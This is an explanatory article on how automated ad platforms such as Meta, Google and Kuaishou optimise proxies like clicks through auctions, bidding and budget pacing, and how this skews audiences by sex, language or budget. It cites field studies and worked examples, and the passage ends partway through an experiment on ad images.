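# Proxy optimisation in automated ad delivery: how ads reach audiences the advertiser did not intend

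## What the advertiser asks for and what the platform optimises

In automated ad delivery, an advertising platform such as Facebook, Instagram or Google chooses who sees an ad among the people the advertiser's settings allow. The ad can reach a different audience from the one the advertiser expected. *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (Keller and Valentino-DeVries, 2024) describes a maker of children's jewellery who promoted photographs of a young girl wearing a charm to Instagram users interested in parenting, ballet and similar topics. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had identified those topics as appealing mostly to women, yet the ads went almost entirely to adult men.

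### The two stages of a campaign

The seller chose the topics, and Meta's software then selected who saw the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), an experimental study of Facebook, calls these two stages ad creation and ad delivery. During ad creation, the advertiser supplies the text, images and a link, selects who may see the ad, and states how much it will pay. The advertiser can select people by age, sex, location or interests, upload a list of customers, or target people who resemble those on such a list. It can name a price per showing or per click, or set a budget and leave the bidding to the platform's software, which is called auto-bidding.

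The advertiser also picks a campaign objective, the event it wants the platform to maximise. In 2019 Facebook grouped its objectives under awareness (as many showings as possible), consideration (clicks and other engagement) and conversion (sales that follow a click).

Delivery starts once the platform has approved the ad. Whenever a person opens the app and an ad space is available, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose settings include that person. Instagram explains on its help page about machine learning in ads that the winning score combines the advertiser's bid, a rating of the ad's quality and the estimated action rate, which is the predicted chance that the person will take "the advertiser's desired action". In practice, this is the action named in the campaign objective, which may differ from what the advertiser wants.

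*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) points out that the platforms keep the inputs to their relevance predictions secret and report results to advertisers only as totals, split at most into coarse groups such as age bands and gender.

Three different groups of people can go by the name of "audience", so it helps to keep them apart:

- The target audience is everyone the advertiser's settings allow to see the ad.
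- The actual audience is the people who saw it.
- The intended audience is the people the advertiser wants to reach, whether or not the settings express that wish.

Braun and Schwartz use the example of a landscaper who designs gardens with native plants. Her target audience is high-income homeowners over 30 within 50 miles of Houston. Her intended audience is the narrower group who would make good leads for her sales team, such as homeowners about to redo their gardens, but the platform has no option for targeting them directly. Her actual audience is the part of the target audience that the platform picks. Its make-up will almost certainly differ from that of the full target audience, a difference known as delivery skew. Skew is not necessarily bad, because she cannot afford to reach everyone and a well-chosen sample of homeowners would probably serve her better than a random one.

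### Impressions, reach, clicks and conversions

Platforms describe the outcome of a campaign with a few counts. An impression is one showing of an ad, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. A click is a tap or click on the ad. A conversion is an action after the ad that the advertiser has asked the platform to count, such as a purchase, a completed form or an app installation.

The apparent make-up of an audience can depend on whether one counts people or impressions. Suppose 1,000 men see an ad six times each and 3,000 women see it twice each. The ad's reach is 4,000 people, a quarter of them men, but men account for half of its 12,000 impressions. A statement that an ad "went to" a certain share of men therefore means little unless one knows which count was used.

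### Three meanings of profit

People often say that ad platforms "optimise for profit". The phrase runs together three quantities.

Ad delivery involves three different quantities. The first is the platform's revenue from advertisers. The second is the return that the platform records for the advertiser, usually the value of the sales it credits to the ads divided by the amount spent on them. Meta reported in June 2026 that its ads returned $4.13 per dollar across more than a million campaigns, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The third quantity is what the advertiser actually wants. For a shop, this is profit from customers who pay more than they cost to win and serve. Other advertisers may have goals without a price, such as an employer that wants a balanced pool of applicants or a health department that wants a warning to reach the people at risk.

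A hypothetical example shows how far the three can diverge. A shop spends $1,000 on ads, and the platform records 50 orders of $60 each. The platform earns $1,000, and the recorded return is 3 ($3,000 in sales divided by $1,000 in ad spending). If each order leaves the shop $30 after the cost of the goods, the shop makes $1,500 on the orders, or $500 after paying for the ads. But if 20 of the 50 buyers would have ordered without seeing any ad, the ads brought in only 30 orders, worth $900 to the shop, and the campaign lost $100. The platform's revenue and the recorded return are the same in both cases.

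The three often align. Braun and Schwartz argue that showing ads to receptive people spares users irrelevant ads and brings in more revenue for both advertiser and platform. An advertiser whose campaigns fail will presumably spend less next year, so a platform has some reason to care about results it does not directly measure.

The advertiser's goal and the platform's differ most plainly when the advertiser wants something other than the largest number of responses. For example, a landscaper might run an A-B test, a comparison of two ads, to learn whether she should present her gardens as decorative or as sustainable. The platform sends each ad to the kind of people likely to respond to it, a pattern called divergent delivery, so the result mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of the people who saw it. A fair comparison would require the same mix of people for both ads, and both the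 platform and the landscaper would lose some responses while the test ran. The landscaper might accept that loss to learn which presentation works better, but Braun and Schwartz conclude that platforms lack the incentive to offer such a test.

Ali (2023), in *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, found that Facebook delivered election ads in line with users' political leanings and that prices differed too. This may make it harder for candidates to reach voters on the other side. For a candidate trying to persuade those voters, reaching them is more useful than reaching supporters who readily click.

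### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks and recorded sales are proxies, measurable quantities that the platform optimises in place of the advertiser's underlying goal. Proxies are useful mostly because they are fast. Clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds, so the software can learn from each showing of an ad, whereas a shop may need a year to find out whether a customer was worth having.

The standard warning about proxies comes from the 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management* by Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. He was writing about the British money supply, but the observation, now known as Goodhart's law, also applies in other fields. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target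 stops being a good measure.

In ad delivery, clicks can stop being a good proxy for sales without anyone cheating. Suppose that one in twenty of the people who click on a shop's ads buys something, and that a click costs 50 cents. A budget of $500 then yields 1,000 clicks and 50 sales. The shop tells the platform to maximise clicks, and the platform finds people who click on many things and cost only 20 cents a click. Now the same $500 yields 2,500 clicks, but if only one in 250 of these people buys, the shop has 10 sales. The old ratio of clicks to sales was accurate for the people who clicked before, but the optimisation changed who clicked. The effect on sales depends on how often the people with cheaper clicks buy, and if they buy often, clicks remain a good enough proxy.

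A click can also be a poor proxy for the interest of the person who sees the ad. Ali found that a minority of users saw most of the ads that users regarded as clickbait or scams.

### Three ways to miss the intended audience

Sometimes the platform counts the wrong event. If the landscaper asks for clicks, she may pay to reach people who like pictures of gardens but don't plan to change their own. PPC Land describes a standing complaint among advertisers that systems optimising for clicks drift towards older people who click more, whatever the brief. It gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear. The natural fix is to count an event closer to the advertiser's purpose, such as a completed enquiry or, better, an enquiry the sales team has judged serious.

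In other cases the event is right, but the people who supply it most cheaply are not the ones the advertiser wants. A shop looking for new customers may ask for purchases, but its existing customers are likely to buy more readily than strangers, and a purchase from either adds one to the count. Meta used to let advertisers cap the share of a budget that went to existing customers. Its current automated campaigns don't have that feature, as Patel (2026) told developers on Meta's behalf in *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0*. Competition between advertisers can also steer ads away from the people an advertiser wants. Ali and colleagues note that some groups attract higher bids than others, so an advertiser with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for those groups and reach more of everyone else. In both cases the advertiser has to make some people worth more to the platform than others,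 or limit what it spends on the unwanted group, because counting purchases more accurately would not help.

The advertiser may also never have stated the requirement. Ali and colleagues placed job ads with identical target audiences and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. An employer might have wanted a balanced pool, but the campaigns did not specify one, and a hundred clicks from men satisfy a request for clicks as well as fifty from men and fifty from women. An American employer could not easily correct this by choosing a different target audience, because Facebook had agreed in a legal settlement to stop advertisers from selecting people by age or gender for job, housing and credit ads.

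One campaign can have more than one of these problems. The employer could ask for completed applications instead of clicks, which would be closer to what it wants, but the request would still not specify the balance of the applicant pool.

### How much of the set-up is automatic

By late 2026 the platforms had taken over many of the choices that advertisers once made when creating ads. Meta sells this automation as Advantage+. According to PPC Land, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of text and images, and the system determines who sees which version, where and at what price. Patel describes the automated set-up as the default for campaigns that promote apps, sales or leads.

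Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a guide for developers, sets three conditions for a campaign to count as fully automated:

- The advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, and does not fix it separately for each group of ads.
- The campaign neither selects nor rules out particular placements, the spots in Meta's apps where ads appear.
- At least one group of ads leaves the choice of people largely to Meta, either through an explicit opt-in or through loose enough settings.

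Advertisers can enter age and gender in such a campaign as suggestions. A seller who suggests "women" tells Meta something about the intended audience, but the target audience still includes men because the settings allow them to see the ad. Location and minimum age remain firm limits in practice, according to PPC Land. Advertisers can still choose stricter settings if they give up the Advantage+ status, although Meta has been withdrawing some of its [exclusion](#) controls.

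The automated campaigns now bring in about a third of Meta's advertising revenue. PPC Land puts their revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate above $75 billion, or about $19 billion a quarter, and Meta's total advertising revenue for that quarter was $59.36 billion. At the end of 2024, the campaigns' annual rate was roughly $20 billion.

Google's nearest equivalent is Performance Max, a type of campaign that buys space across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other services at once. According to *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser provides a budget, a conversion goal, creative material and hints about likely customers, which Google calls audience signals. Google states in *About audience signals for Performance Max campaigns* that ads may go to people outside the signals if they seem likely to convert. On its product page, Google lists bidding,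 budgets, audiences, creative work and attribution (crediting sales to ads) among the tasks it gives to AI. Google therefore both chooses the audience and decides which sales to credit to the ads.

Older ways of buying search ads are moving in the same direction. Google planned to switch several of them to AI Max automatically in September 2026. AI Max uses an advertiser's ads and website to find more searches to advertise on. In June, Google postponed the switch for one of them, Dynamic Search Ads, to February 2027 after advertisers objected to a change so close to their busiest season, as PPC Land reported.

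In October 2026, Meta announced that its business assistant would keep a record of what an advertiser had tried in the previous quarter and what goals the advertiser had described, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*. Advertisers can also build campaigns by conversation and search for audiences in ordinary language, according to *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026), in the Brazilian trade paper Meio & Mensagem. A seller can express far more of her purpose in a sentence than in a list of interests. But Meta's guide for developers still begins with the choice of an objective, which for a shop is sales.

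## How the auction and the budget decide who sees an ad

A campaign reaches the people whose auctions it wins, so its audience depends on the budget and rival bids as well as on how likely each person is to respond. Differences in the price of reaching different people can skew the audience even when the platform predicts everyone's response correctly.

### One ad opportunity, step by step

Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, a textbook for engineers, follows a single campaign through a simplified version of LinkedIn's ad system. An advertiser has $1,000 to spend on clicks from machine-learning engineers. Each time a member opens LinkedIn, the software works through roughly these steps:

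1. It collects the campaigns whose settings include this person. The example campaign qualifies if the member's profile lists the right job title.
2. It narrows the field. Too many campaigns qualify for the most accurate models to examine them all, so faster and rougher models discard most of them.
3. A prediction model estimates the chance that this person will click on each remaining ad.
4. Bidding software chooses how much to offer for a click, given the remaining budget, the size of the target audience and any limit the advertiser has set on costs.
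5. The auction ranks the ads by bid per click × predicted click rate × 1,000, which converts every offer into dollars per 1,000 impressions. The ads with the highest scores fill the available spaces.
6. The platform charges the advertiser for the impression, or later for a click or a conversion, depending on the type of campaign.

Budget pacing, the spreading of a budget over the life of a campaign, runs alongside these steps and affects the bid.

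The ranking can favour a lower bid. An advertiser who offers $2 a click for an ad with a predicted click rate of 1% scores $20 per thousand impressions. An offer of $3 a click for an ad with a predicted rate of 0.5% scores only $15. Ali and colleagues note that platforms also sometimes disregard a bid from an advertiser whose ad the person has just seen.

Meta ranks ads in a similar way, with one addition. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as:

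total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The product of the first two terms is the opportunity's average value to the advertiser. Ad quality is Meta's overall rating of the content, including the image and text. Because Meta adds this rating instead of multiplying by it, a good rating can lift an ad that few people are likely to act on. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 for a click on an ad with an estimated action rate of 1%, which scores 2 cents before quality is added. Another bids $4 for a click on an ad with a rate of 0.4%, which scores 1.6 cents. The second ad wins if its quality rating is more than 0.4 cents higher.

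Meta's software controls all three terms, including the bid, and advertisers cannot see them. Meta also uses its Variance Reduction System to adjust the bid to balance the audiences of housing, job and credit ads.

In a second-price auction, which most of the published theory assumes, the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up, which is often less than it bid. Some platforms use first-price auctions, where the winner pays its full bid, so the bidding software has to bid less than the ad slot is worth to the advertiser. Under both rules, the price of reaching a person depends on how much other advertisers want to reach that person.

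The event that triggers the charge also matters, because an advertiser who pays for impressions bears the loss if the platform overestimates the response, while one who pays only for completed actions does not. Chen notes that Meta frequently charges for impressions even when a campaign optimises for clicks or sales, whereas Google offers search campaigns in which advertisers pay only for clicks.

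### The problem the bidding software solves

An advertiser that uses auto-bidding can set other limits besides its budget. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, by Google researchers Liaw and Zhu (2025), gives the example of a target cost per conversion.

Engineers write the bidding task as an optimisation problem. Suppose a campaign will meet a long series of ad opportunities in a day. For opportunity *t*, let *r* be the predicted chance of a click and *c* the price of the impression. Let *x* be 1 if the campaign buys the impression and 0 if it does not. With a budget of *B* and a limit of *C* on the average cost of a click, the software should choose the purchases that

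maximise Σ *xₜrₜ*

subject to Σ *xₜcₜ* ≤ *B* and Σ *xₜcₜ* ≤ *C* × Σ *xₜrₜ*

The first line is the expected number of clicks. The second line keeps total spending within the budget and the average cost of a click within the limit. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states the same problem for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, with the value of conversions in place of clicks. The problem represents each person only by a price and a predicted response, so sex, age and language matter only if they affect one of those numbers.

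Without the cost limit, this is the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. Each impression is an item, its price is the weight, and its predicted clicks are the value. A good solution is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight until the bag is full. For an ad campaign, this means buying the impressions with the most predicted clicks per dollar. Chen shows that this method falls short of the best possible result by no more than the value of one impression, which is negligible in a campaign that buys thousands.

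The software cannot sort the impressions in advance, because they arrive one at a time. It can get round this by treating each dollar of budget as having a cost in clicks, λ (the Greek letter lambda). An impression then brings *r* expected clicks and uses up budget worth λ*c* clicks, so it is worth buying if

*r* > λ*c*, or equivalently *c* ÷ *r* < 1 ÷ λ

The left side of the second inequality is the cost of a predicted click from this person, and the right side is a cut-off, in dollars per click, for the whole campaign. In a second-price auction, the software can apply the cut-off without knowing the price in advance. It bids *r* ÷ λ for the impression and wins whenever the price is lower, so it offers the same amount, 1 ÷ λ, for a predicted click from anyone. In Liaw and Zhu's more general description, the optimal bid is a fixed multiple of each opportunity's value.

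The best cut-off is the one that just uses up the budget. With a small budget, the cut-off is low and the campaign reaches only the people whose predicted clicks are cheapest. As the budget grows, the cut-off rises and the campaign also reaches people whose predicted clicks are more expensive. A cost limit changes the cut-off but not the order of purchase. The best bid is still a constant amount per click, now equal to (1 + μ*C*) ÷ (λ + μ), where μ measures how tightly the cost limit binds.

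The derivation assumes that prices and click rates follow stable patterns and that the predictions are right. Real systems have to keep correcting themselves, and platforms can add their own conditions. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), also from Kuaishou, describes a version in which the bidding software must also meet targets for the platform, such as keeping its total revenue at or above a benchmark. The paper shows how a platform can build its own revenue into the bidding problem, but not whether Meta or Google does so.

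### A dancewear shop with $1,000

In a hypothetical example, a shop that sells children's dancewear gives a platform $1,000 to spend on clicks. The example leaves out ad quality and assumes that the platform predicts every click rate correctly.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 impressions | $20 | $8 |
| Share of impressions that lead to a click | 1% | 0.8% |
| Cost of a click | $2 | $1 |
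| Share of clicks that lead to a sale | 5% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a sale | $40 | $200 |

Women click on the shop's ad more often than men, and a click from a woman is ten times as likely to end in a sale. But reaching women costs two and a half times as much, which more than cancels their higher click rate. The $1,000 budget buys 125,000 impressions, 1,000 clicks and 5 sales if it all goes on men, and 50,000 impressions, 500 clicks and 25 sales if it all goes on women. The software chooses men because the shop asked for clicks, but it would have chosen women if the shop had asked for sales.

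Suppose the shop's bid per click rises slowly from zero. A thousand impressions shown to men bring 8 clicks on average and have a going price of $8, so the shop can win them once it bids more than $1 a click. A thousand impressions shown to women bring 10 clicks, but the going price is $20, so the shop must bid more than $2 a click. At any bid between $1 and $2, it wins impressions shown to men but none shown to women. The software does not need to bid above $2 until it has bought all the available impressions for men.

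How soon that happens depends on the budget. Suppose that 250,000 impressions to men and 200,000 to women are available each day at these prices:

| Daily budget | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Men's share of impressions | Clicks | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 125,000 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 100% | 2,000 | 10 |
| $3,000 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 83% | 2,500 | 35 |
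| $6,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 56% | 4,000 | 110 |

With a budget of $2,000 a day or less, the shop's ads never reach a woman, although its settings allow it. As the owner raises the daily budget from $1,000 to $6,000, the cost of a sale falls from $200 to about $55. The average cost of a click rises from $1 to $1.50, so she could easily mistake the extra spending for waste if she looked only at clicks.

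A cost limit could make matters worse. If the owner caps the average cost of a click at $1.20, the campaign spends at most $3,000 a day, however large its budget. If the cap is $1, no women see the ad.

In real markets, prices and click rates vary from person to person and hour to hour, so some women cost less per click than some men. With a small budget, the ad would then reach mostly men, along with the women whose predicted clicks were cheap. The mix would shift gradually as the budget grew.

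### Budget pacing

The shop's budget also has to last. If the software bids too high in the morning, the money may run out by lunchtime. Pacing software therefore compares actual spending with a schedule and raises or lowers the bid to keep spending on track. According to Yang and colleagues, platforms typically update their bidding settings at intervals such as 30 minutes, rather than after every auction. In the system that Wu and colleagues tested at Kuaishou, a language model sets limits on the bids once an hour, a second program chooses among several bidding methods every two minutes, and the chosen method bids in each auction.

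If prices and click rates stay steady all day, the best schedule spends in proportion to the number of auctions in each hour. Chen shows that when they vary, the software should move money towards the hours in which an extra dollar brings the most conversions, until an extra dollar brings the same number at any hour. This is the cheapest-first rule applied to time. It can also change the make-up of the audience, since people who are online mainly in the expensive hours will see fewer of the ads.

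Throttling, an alternative to lowering the bid, keeps the bid fixed and enters the campaign in only a random share of auctions. With a fixed bid of $3 a click, the dancewear shop would win auctions for both men and women and would spend $6,000 a day if it entered every auction. To stay within its $1,000 budget, it could enter one auction in six at random. It would then buy about 42,000 impressions to men and 33,000 to women, which would bring around 670 clicks and 18 sales. Lowering the bid instead brings 1,000 clicks and 5 sales, all from men, so it is the better method for a platform that has promised as many clicks as possible. A small budget leads to an all-male audience only because the software makes the money last by bidding less.

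### How other advertisers' bids skew the audience

The example took the prices of $20 and $8 as given, but in a real auction they come from other advertisers' bids. Suppose a homeware retailer is competing for the same people. Men and women both click on its ad 2% of the time, but women who click buy more often, so the retailer offers $1 for a click from a woman and 40 cents for a click from a man. This works out at $20 per 1,000 impressions for women and $8 for men, which the dancewear shop has to beat.

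Now suppose the retailer stops advertising, and the next-best offer is $6 per 1,000 impressions for either sex. A click from a woman now costs the dancewear shop 60 cents and a click from a man 75 cents, so the software shows the ad to women first. The shop's audience has switched from men to women, although its ad, its settings and the platform's predictions have not changed.

The skew towards men comes from a rule that selects the cheapest clicks in a market where women's attention costs more. It does not require anyone to be prejudiced about who should see dancewear. The retailer pays more for women because they are its better customers, and the platform's predictions about the dancewear ad are accurate and favour women. If rival advertisers paid more for men, ads with small budgets would drift towards women instead.

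### The STEM careers ad

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) provides the best-known field evidence for this mechanism. Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which ran the same plain ad on Facebook in 191 countries. Every campaign targeted men and women aged 18 or over. The website offered at most 20 cents a click, and later raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the ad had reached too few people.

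Men received about 2.53 million impressions, 28% more than the roughly 1.98 million women received. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men who saw it, so the gap in reach was wider than the gap in impressions.

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several other explanations for why fewer women saw the ad. Women clicked on 0.167% of impressions and men on 0.131%, so women did not seem less interested. Women were also more active than men on Facebook, so they were not hard to find there. If the software had learned from local prejudice, the gap might have been larger in countries where women had less schooling or fewer jobs, but World Bank data showed no such pattern.

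Prices were a better explanation. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers for each group averaged 45 cents a click. They were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, and the gap was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. The website paid almost exactly the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents, but this is consistent with the explanation because it had set the same maximum bid for everyone. It would have lost the auctions for the most expensive women, and the average price paid does not include lost auctions. Separate data from an online retailer suggested why other advertisers might value women more. After clicking on the retailer's ads, women were more likely than men to go on towards a purchase.

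Lambrecht and Tucker then ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms:

| Platform | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Click rate (men / women) | Cost of a click (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% / 1.71% | $0.19 / $0.20 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% / 0.27% | $0.95 / $1.74 |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | not available | not available |

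Men saw more of the ads on every platform, but the reasons may differ between platforms. On Instagram, women clicked less often than men, so predicted lower interest could explain some of the gap. On Twitter, the campaign spent about 71 cents per 1,000 impressions on men and 59 cents on women, so women do not appear to have been more expensive to reach there. This comparison is rough because Twitter charged for engagement with the ad rather than for impressions.

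The click rates on Facebook are also weaker evidence than they appear. If women cost more to reach, the women reached by a campaign with a fixed bid per click will mainly be those with unusually high predicted click rates. These women may then click more than the men who see the ad, even if women in general are no more interested. The higher click rate is therefore consistent with the price explanation, but it does not rule out a role for prediction. Lambrecht and Tucker called their evidence on prices suggestive because they could not observe the algorithm.

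This explanation is awkward for regulators who want platforms to publish their code. An inspector would have found a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down, with nothing in it about women and science. To see the imbalance, the inspector would also have needed to know about the market in which the program was bidding.

### The same ad on different budgets

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly in 2019. They ran one ad on Facebook several times at each of six daily budgets ($1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50), keeping the content and target audience the same. They did the experiment once targeting everyone in the United States and once targeting groups of users they had selected by generating random phone numbers.

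The campaigns with the smallest budgets reached an audience that was more than 55% male, and those with the largest budgets reached one that was less than 45% male. The correlation between budget and the proportion of men was −0.88 for the national audience and −0.73 for the phone-number groups, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Both correlations were very unlikely to be due to chance.

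One would expect this pattern if women cost more to reach and a larger budget raises the bid. It also fits Facebook's American membership, which Lambrecht and Tucker put at 46% male. The larger budgets brought the male share of the audience close to that figure, and the smallest ones left it furthest away.

The ad never changed, so a stereotype about its content cannot easily explain why its audience changed. However, the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of price, because a larger budget also brings in more responses, which the platform can use to revise its predictions. The effect was also moderate, a shift of somewhat more than ten percentage points over a fiftyfold increase in budget. Ali and colleagues found much larger skews among their job ads, which ran on equal budgets, so competition only partly explains who sees an ad.

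### Food benefits and Spanish speakers

Costs can also differ between language groups. GetCalFresh, a service built by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food benefits and finds many of its applicants through Google search ads. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home. Yet Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues reported in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023) that Spanish speakers accounted for only about 7% of the applications that came through the ads under Google's default division of the budget.

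In the autumn of 2020, the researchers measured the difference in cost by running one campaign on English search terms and another on Spanish terms, only for people who had set Google to Spanish. The campaigns took turns in four-hour blocks so that they would not bid against each other. For about two weeks, Google's software bid for as many applications as possible, and an application from the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much on average as one from the English campaign. For the next two weeks, the software bid towards a target cost of $2.97 per application, and the ratio fell to 1.4.

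The size of the penalty therefore depended heavily on the bidding method, possibly because relatively few people search for food benefits in Spanish. Software set to spend a whole budget on a small number of searches may have to bid high for each one, whereas a target cost limits its bids.

Because of the higher costs, GetCalFresh had to choose between getting more applications overall and getting a larger share from Spanish speakers. With roughly $400 a day, the English campaign alone would bring in about 36 applications from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers. The Spanish campaign alone would bring in about 7 from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers. If results scale evenly as the budget is split between the two, as Koenecke and colleagues assume, raising the Spanish speakers' share to 23% would mean spending a little over two-fifths of the budget on the Spanish campaign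 and would cut the daily total from 39 applications to about 31.

Researchers asked 1,532 Americans to make choices of this kind. They estimated that most people in every demographic group they examined would accept fewer applications overall to reach more Spanish speakers. Support for maximising total applications was highest among Republicans, at slightly under half. GetCalFresh later changed its budget so that the share of Spanish speakers would roughly match their share of people in poverty.

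The California results show that seeking the cheapest applications can leave out a group the advertiser wants to reach. They are weaker evidence about competition, because Koenecke and colleagues could not tell whether the extra cost came from a shortage of Spanish searches, Google's quality ratings for Spanish ads or the minimum prices Google sets. They also counted only completed applications, so the 7% figure does not show how many Spanish speakers saw an ad and decided not to apply.

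### Evidence from 2024 onwards

All three studies predate today's level of automation. In the STEM test, for example, the website still chose its own maximum bid. But the basic mechanism has survived. Imana and colleagues describe a Meta auction in 2025 that still multiplies a bid by an estimated action rate, and the Kuaishou papers of 2026 still treat bidding as a search for the most value within a budget.

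*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports more recent field data from work with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, the agency ran two campaigns that differed only in what Google's software maximised. Among people whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the campaign that maximised clicks and 48.6% in the campaign that maximised conversions, which here meant further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

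The difference between the campaigns does not establish the cause. Men clicked more often than women in the campaign for clicks, the opposite of what happened in the Facebook STEM test, so the software could have favoured men for their clicks whatever the prices were. Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the cause without access to Google's system.

Better evidence about prices came in early 2025, when the agency ran separate campaigns for men and women for six weeks, so the software could no longer move money from one sex to the other. Among the campaigns that maximised clicks, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that women cost about 10% more to reach. That gap is far smaller than in the dancewear example, and where prices vary widely within each sex, it would make an audience more male without excluding women.

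## How predicted response steers an ad towards a group

The STEM and budget experiments were mainly about price. The platform's predictions of who will respond to an ad can also skew its audience, even when everyone costs the same to reach. The platform makes these predictions before anyone has seen the ad.

### Predicting the response to a new ad

A new ad has no clicks yet, but the platform has a long record of who responded to earlier ads. Ali and colleagues describe how platforms use this record to steer new ads towards people who seem likely to be interested, and towards others like them. In outline, the software analyses the ad's picture, text and linked page, and looks for earlier ads with similar features. It then estimates a higher chance of response for people who responded to those ads or who behave like people who did.

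Platforms publish few details of their models, but a common design turns the ad into one list of numbers and the person's past behaviour into another list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, *s*. It then converts the score into a probability:

predicted response = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of −5 means a predicted response of about 0.7%, and a score of −4.6 means about 1%. During training, the software adjusts the lists so that combinations of ads and people that led to clicks get higher scores. Ads for dumb-bells and protein powder end up with similar lists because similar people clicked on them. A new ad with a barbell in the picture starts out with much the same audience.

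The model can steer an ad towards men or women without data on anyone's sex. The pages people follow and the ads they click on provide much of the same information, so deleting sex from the data would not remove the pattern.

### How early responses shape later delivery

Once the ad is running, people's responses start to revise the estimate. In a simple version, the software treats its starting guess as if it came from a certain number of earlier impressions. If the guess is *p* and has the weight of *m* impressions, then after *n* real impressions and *k* clicks the estimate is

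(*m* × *p* + *k*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

The guess dominates at first and matters less as the data come in. But the data come only from people who see the ad.

Suppose the dancewear shop launches a new ad, and 1,000 impressions now cost $8 for either sex. Women would click on 1% of impressions and men on 0.8%. The software estimates the rate for men correctly but puts the rate for women at 0.6%. By these estimates, a click costs $1 from a man and $1.33 from a woman, so the software shows the ad to men. The shop's $1,000 buys 125,000 impressions and 1,000 clicks, which confirm the estimate for men. The estimate for women stays at 0.6% because no woman has seen the ad. The same money spent on women would have brought 1,250 clicks.

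When a platform overestimates a group's interest, it shows the group more ads, and the response corrects the estimate. Suppose the software correctly predicts that women will click on 1% of impressions but predicts 1.2% for men, and gives the prediction for men the weight of 10,000 impressions. It shows the ad to men first, but they click on only 0.8% of impressions. After about 10,000 impressions, which cost $80, the estimate for men has fallen to 1%, and the software begins to favour women. The platform may never correct an underestimate, because it may show the group too few ads to detect the error.

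A platform can guard against this by exploring, or deliberately showing an ad to some people whose predicted response is low. In the first example, 10,000 impressions shown to women would on average have raised their estimate to the level of men's. If the low estimate had been right, the platform would have lost only 20 clicks, getting 60 from women instead of the 80 expected from men.

Real delivery is less stark. Predictions differ from person to person, so some women would still see the ad, and women's responses to other dancewear ads would help correct the estimate. The problem should be worst when a platform rarely shows a group any ads of a given type. Ali and colleagues give the example of someone Facebook has wrongly judged uninterested in working at a lumber yard. That person does not see the job ads and has no practical way to discover the mistake.

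*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes part of this loop as possible, since the algorithm may learn to favour a group that responds well to an image. The experiments that follow mostly test the platform's initial assessment of an ad, so they are not direct evidence of how strong the loop is.

### What the platform reads in an ad

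To isolate the effect of content, researchers run pairs of ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and change only the content. Competing bids and the times people are online then affect both ads equally. The audience does not need equal numbers of men and women, because the researchers compare the two ads with each other.

Ali and colleagues used this method on Facebook with an ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. They then removed parts of the ads to see which mattered. When only the links were left, the audience was 48% male for the link to a bodybuilding site and 40% male for the link to the website of the magazine *Elle*. Adding headlines and text made little difference, but adding the pictures brought back the large gap.

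The gap was there from the start of the campaigns, which suggests that it didn't arise from men clicking on the bodybuilding ad and Facebook then showing it to more men. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

The researchers then made pictures that software could read but people could not see. They took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. On Facebook, the copies looked like blank white squares, which the researchers confirmed by sending the ads to themselves. They ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five truly blank images as ads with the same text and link.

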